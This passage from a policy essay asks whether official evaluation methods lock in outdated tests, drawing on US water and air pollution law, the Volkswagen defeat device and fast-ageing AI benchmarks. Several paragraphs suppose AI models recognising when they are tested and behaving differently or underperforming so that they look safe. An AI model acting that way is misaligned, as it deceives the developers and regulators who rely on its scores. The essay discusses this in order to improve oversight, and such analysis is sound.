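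Proving lock-in requires knowing that another method is better. In aviation, nobody has publicly measured how much safety DO-178C provides, so nobody can show that an alternative would provide more. AI evaluations have the same problem. The most useful evidence therefore comes from pollution control, where people can measure the results.

### When a company would switch

Suppose that a company is thinking of replacing an accepted test. Let *G* be what it gains from better safety if it can use the new test, *D* the cost of developing the test, and *E* the cost of proving that it is at least as good as the old one. Let *q* be the chance that officials reject it, and *L* the loss from a rejection, such as a delayed release. Switching pays if

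(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L* > *D* + *E*

or, rearranged,

*G* > (*D* + *E* + *qL*) / (1 − *q*)

If there is no official method, the company has nothing to prove and nobody can reject the test, so it switches whenever *G* is greater than *D*. The numbers below are invented, and *D* is $10 million throughout.

If a statute allows only the old test, the company has to persuade the legislature to amend it. Suppose the company spends $10 million on evidence and lobbying and has a 90% chance of failing. It keeps running the old test in the meantime, so failure causes no delay. The new test must be worth $20 million / 0.1, or $200 million.

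If the old test appears only in guidance, proof might cost $5 million, and there might be a 30% chance of a rejection that delays a release and costs $10 million. The expected cost of delay is then $3 million, so the gain must exceed ($10 million + $5 million + $3 million) / 0.7, or about $26 million.

Under a safe harbour, the company can use a new method without anyone's permission, but it gives up protection in court. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening under the new method and would do $2 billion of damage, and losing the protection makes liability 40 percentage points more likely. The expected cost of losing the protection is then 0.01 × 0.4 × $2 billion, or $8 million. With $1 million for documenting the new method, the company needs a gain of $19 million.

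| | Cost of proof | Chance of rejection | Other cost | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No official method | None | None | None | $10 million |
| Statute | $10 million | 90% | None | $200 million |
| Guidance | $5 million | 30% | $10 million if rejected | $26 million |
| Safe harbour | $1 million | None | $8 million in expected liability | $19 million |

On these numbers, guidance locks methods in much less than a statute does. It still deters the company from using a test worth $15 million to it, which it would have adopted if there were no official method. The safe harbour's effect depends on the size of the possible accident. If the damage would be $10 billion, losing the protection costs the company $40 million, and a new method has to be worth $51 million to the company before it will switch. A safe harbour may therefore discourage new methods most where the danger is greatest,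 at least for a company rich enough to pay the damages.

Companies sometimes fail to switch for reasons unrelated to official methods. If a new test would save the public $100 million but the company only $8 million, the company will ignore it under any of these regimes. Paying for proof also has some benefit, because some tests that look better turn out to be worse. If officials publish their decisions, each company has a reason to wait for a competitor to pay for the proof.

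### Reference technologies in American pollution law

Congress based much of American water law on technology in 1972, after states had mostly failed to set standards for the quality of the water itself. Under the Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) works out what the best available equipment in an industry can achieve and sets discharge limits, usually numerical, to match. The equipment used to set the limits is called the *reference technology*, but a factory may meet them by any method.

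A committee that advised EPA on technology thought the freedom to use something else was worth less than it appeared. *Barriers to Environmental Technology Innovation and Use* (Swift, 1998) quotes its finding that such limits "have a strong tendency to lock in the technology" that EPA used to show they were achievable. The reasons fit the switching condition well. Permits for unfamiliar equipment took longer and were less certain. A company got no reward for beating the limit and no protection if new equipment failed, and a supplier that had persuaded one state's officials had to start again in the next state. Towns with a tight deadline to build a sewage works sometimes chose a conventional design because they didn't have time to get another one approved.

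Swift's own case studies support a narrower claim. Of the four industries that faced limits on particular pollutants, two had only one acceptable technology, and both of those limits were on air pollution. Large bakeries, for example, had to cut ethanol emissions by at least 80%, and EPA recognised only catalytic oxidation as able to do it. Some cheaper devices that used less energy fell slightly short. They couldn't get permits, so their makers couldn't run the commercial trials that might have improved them. A new AI test that starts out a little less reliable than the established one could likewise be kept out of use before it can be improved. But paper mills, which faced limits on water pollution, still had several technologies to choose from.

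The best evidence on later innovation under the water law goes against lock-in. Peredo-Alvarez, Bellas and Lange (2015), in *Mandate a Man to Fish?*, studied about a thousand cooling systems at American power plants. A once-through system draws in water, heats it and returns it to the river or sea, while a recirculating system reuses its water. The law favours recirculating systems but lets a plant use a once-through system if its operator can show that the warm water won't upset the balance of local aquatic life.

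Power companies largely followed the law's preference. The share of new units using once-through systems, which the law disfavoured, fell from 73% before the Act to 21% after it. The continued use of these systems suggests that plants could use the exception in practice.

Cooling systems also got better. Before the Act, each year's new systems withdrew about 1% more water than the previous year's, after adjusting for the type of system and the size of the generator. After the Act, each year's new systems withdrew 2% to 4% less than the previous year's. The heat that new systems discharged rose 3% a year before the Act and fell 4% to 8% a year afterwards.

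So a legal preference for one technology did not stop engineers from improving cooling systems. But the study compares a technology standard with the period before the Act, when power plants' cooling water was almost unregulated, so it can't show whether a pure outcome rule would have done better. Other changes in the 1970s may also have affected the results.

According to Swift, federal limits on sulphur dioxide before 1990 in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove the gas from the exhaust. Scrubbers had no competition for more than a decade and improved very little. In 1990 Congress capped total emissions instead, which let power companies switch to low-sulphur coal, and scrubbers soon improved significantly. Swift reports estimated compliance costs of $4.5 billion a year under a required percentage reduction and $1.2 billion under a cap with trading.

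Competition may explain why cooling systems improved and scrubbers didn't, though Peredo-Alvarez and colleagues leave the cause open. The exception for once-through systems meant that makers of recirculating systems still had to compete with them. If competition was the cause, an equivalence clause that some companies actually use could lead to improvements in the accepted method as well as admit new ones.

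Even where companies innovated, the limits often stayed the same. Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, counted 1,122 technology-based standards under the Clean Water Act and found that EPA had left more than 72% of them unrevised. The average standard was about 22 years old. EPA had revised about half of the comparable standards under the Clean Air Act, but ten of the 14 air revisions that Blais and Wagner examined were minor or technical, such as changing "metric ton" to "megagram".

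Blais and Wagner assumed, plausibly, that better technology had appeared in those decades, but they did not measure it. The Environmental Integrity Project (2024), a campaign group, found that discharge limits for almost two thirds of the industries covered were still between 30 and 50 years old, although EPA must review them at least every five years.

Old limits are still better than none. In *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, Wagner had earlier picked such standards as the best innovation in environmental law. They let EPA start reducing pollution without first settling how much harm each factory did. The need to settle that first had made earlier laws fail. An AI regulator that names an imperfect test could defend it on similar grounds.

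### Volkswagen and the fixed test

A test that never changes also gives companies time to learn how to beat it. American limits on nitrogen oxides from cars were an outcome rule, and EPA checked compliance with a laboratory procedure that every carmaker knew in detail. As EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains, Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. The software recognized the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The first notice, in September 2015, covered roughly 499,000 cars in the United States, according to the Congressional Research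 Service.

EPA's routine checks had not caught this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens, on the road. The road results didn't match the laboratory results. EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) then investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports.

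Officials had seen something similar before the Volkswagen scandal. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that makers of heavy truck engines in the 1990s programmed them to meet emissions limits at the speeds and loads used in the test. After some time on the open road, the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more. The engines released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, and the makers agreed to pay $83 million. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the EPA could readily have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal.

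This is close to harmful lock-in, since a better check existed and was cheap enough for a non-profit to fund. But no official had turned down a carmaker that wanted to use road tests, because carmakers had no reason to ask. It was the regulator that failed to switch. Changing a test is also hard for officials, who have to design the new one, defend it against industry and explain why they trusted the old one.

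A week after the notice, EPA issued guidance telling manufacturers to expect additional testing for such devices. It then tested every 2015 and 2016 light-duty diesel model sold in the United States. From 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

Coglianese argues in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review) that an outcome rule can only be as good as the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes. A test can mislead even when companies don't cheat. In a later essay in the same publication, Coglianese gives the example of medicine bottles that had to pass a test of whether children could open them. Many adults couldn't open them either, and some left the caps off, which put children at more risk. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults could open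 the bottles.

EPA still had good reason to keep the laboratory test. Laboratory results are easier to repeat than road results, which vary with traffic and weather, and the researchers noticed the problem because the two disagreed. Adding a second method that a company can't easily anticipate is safer than relying on the laboratory test alone. Such a method matters for AI because models can often recognise a test. A model might also learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately.

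### How quickly AI tests age

AI tests become outdated much faster than laboratory tests for cars, which can stay useful for many years if nobody cheats. When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The top score therefore rose about three points a month over 22 months, though the later model could use tools, which may account for part of the rise. If a regulator had chosen 50% as a seemingly distant warning level in January 2025 and planned to review it after two years, the period the EU code's chairs suggested for the code, models would have passed it before the first review.

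Tests of dangerous capabilities become outdated in the same way. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that some risk models rely on, has 40 tasks. In the 2024 paper that introduced it, the best model solved fewer than one in five without help. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them given many attempts at each. The two results are not strictly comparable, but the test can clearly measure little further improvement. Each puzzle is worth 2.5 percentage points, so one lucky solution could reverse the ranking of two strong models.

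Lock-in is more harmful when tests age quickly, because a required test loses its value sooner. It may also be less likely, since everyone can see when the leading models all score near the maximum, as they did on the two prompt injection tests that OpenAI retired.

A test can also go out of date without anyone noticing. If newer models detect that they are being tested and underperform, or if the testers' prompts no longer draw out what the models can do, scores stay low and the models look safe. Officials would have no obvious reason to replace the test, and a developer that wanted to replace it would have to argue that its own model was more dangerous than the accepted evidence suggested. Expiry dates would help because someone would have to re-examine even a test that seems to be working.

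### Whether guidance is easier to correct than a statute

EPA issued guidance a week after the Volkswagen notice, faster than any legislature could have amended a statute. The EU AI Office can change its reading of "state of the art" without waiting for the code's next review. Considering only how quickly it can change, informal prescription should lock in methods less firmly than a written rule that requires a particular method.

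Regulators may leave a document unchanged even when they could revise it quickly. EPA can update its database of chemical toxicity without making a formal rule, but Blais and Wagner found evidence that it had been unduly slow to do so. They also describe an American workplace limit for beryllium, a toxic metal, that two scientists reportedly settled on during a taxi ride in the 1940s. The government adopted the limit as law in 1970 and still hadn't revised it in 2008.

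The air quality standards for ozone and fine particles are exceptions, because EPA has regularly revised them. Blais and Wagner attribute this partly to compulsory reviews that courts can enforce and partly to a better balance of interest groups. Most technology standards lack that balance, because industry has strong reasons to resist a stricter limit and few members of the public know the limit exists. If Blais and Wagner are right, an AI test is more likely to stay current when outsiders can demand a review and have enough information to argue for a replacement.

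Guidance is weak on both counts. Blais and Wagner point out that agencies use it to avoid the slow process of making formal rules, but that process includes public comment, which can expose mistakes. There may also be nobody in charge of a method that spreads through auditors' lists, insurers' standards and companies' templates. The AI Office could withdraw its own interpretation, but it couldn't make an insurer remove a test from a checklist.

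Shared tests have benefits, however they come about. Developers, officials and the public can compare models only if several companies run the same test in the same way. The rise in scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* is easy to see because developers kept using it. A shared test also gives researchers a clear target, including those who want to show that the test is flawed. These benefits remain even if other evidence is accepted too. A developer could run a common test for comparison and a newer one for its own safety decisions. That would cost more, but an automated benchmark is cheap to run compared with a human uplift study.

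### Effects on safety research

Official lists might also influence which methods researchers develop. A company that funds research will prefer a method it can use for compliance, and an academic may find it easier to get a grant to improve a listed type of study than to invent a new one.

To illustrate the possible effect with the earlier numbers, suppose a company has ten ideas for new tests, worth $5 million, $10 million and so on up to $50 million, and each costs $10 million to develop. With no official method, eight are worth pursuing. Under guidance that requires a gain of $26 million, only five are. The company drops the three least valuable of the eight, which account for $30 million of the group's $180 million value after development costs. The loss would be larger if small improvements lead to big ones, or if researchers can't tell in advance which ideas are the valuable ones.

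None of the studies discussed here measures whether AI safety researchers have moved towards methods that laws or codes list. The nearest evidence is on investment in pollution control. Swift reports that venture capital for environmental technology in the United States fell from $200 million in 1990 to $30 million in 1996, while the industry grew from $149 billion to $181 billion. Financiers said they had stopped investing partly because new products had to satisfy regulators as well as customers and needed separate approval in each state.

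Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because venture capital had risen from $120 million in 1988 under much the same system. Swift answers that limits had become stricter, so fewer technologies could meet them. That may be right, but the figures alone aren't enough to separate this effect from other changes in what investors wanted.

The effect should also be weaker in AI safety research than in pollution control. Blais and Wagner fear a vicious circle in which old limits leave no market for better pollution-control equipment, because companies buy it mainly to satisfy the law. AI developers want some evaluations for their own purposes, such as checking whether attackers can hijack a product. The EU code's list is also broad, and its requirement for state-of-the-art methods gives companies a reason to fund new ones. The effect would probably be stronger for tests with no commercial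 benefit to the developer, such as those for rare catastrophic misuse.

Researchers could check this by classifying grants and papers on AI evaluation by whether the EU code lists the method, then comparing the trends before and after the code's publication in July 2025. They would need to account for its drafters having chosen methods that were already popular. A shift towards listed methods would still not prove harmful lock-in, since those methods may be worth the money. It would be stronger evidence if a promising unlisted method lost its funding because developers couldn't use it to show compliance.
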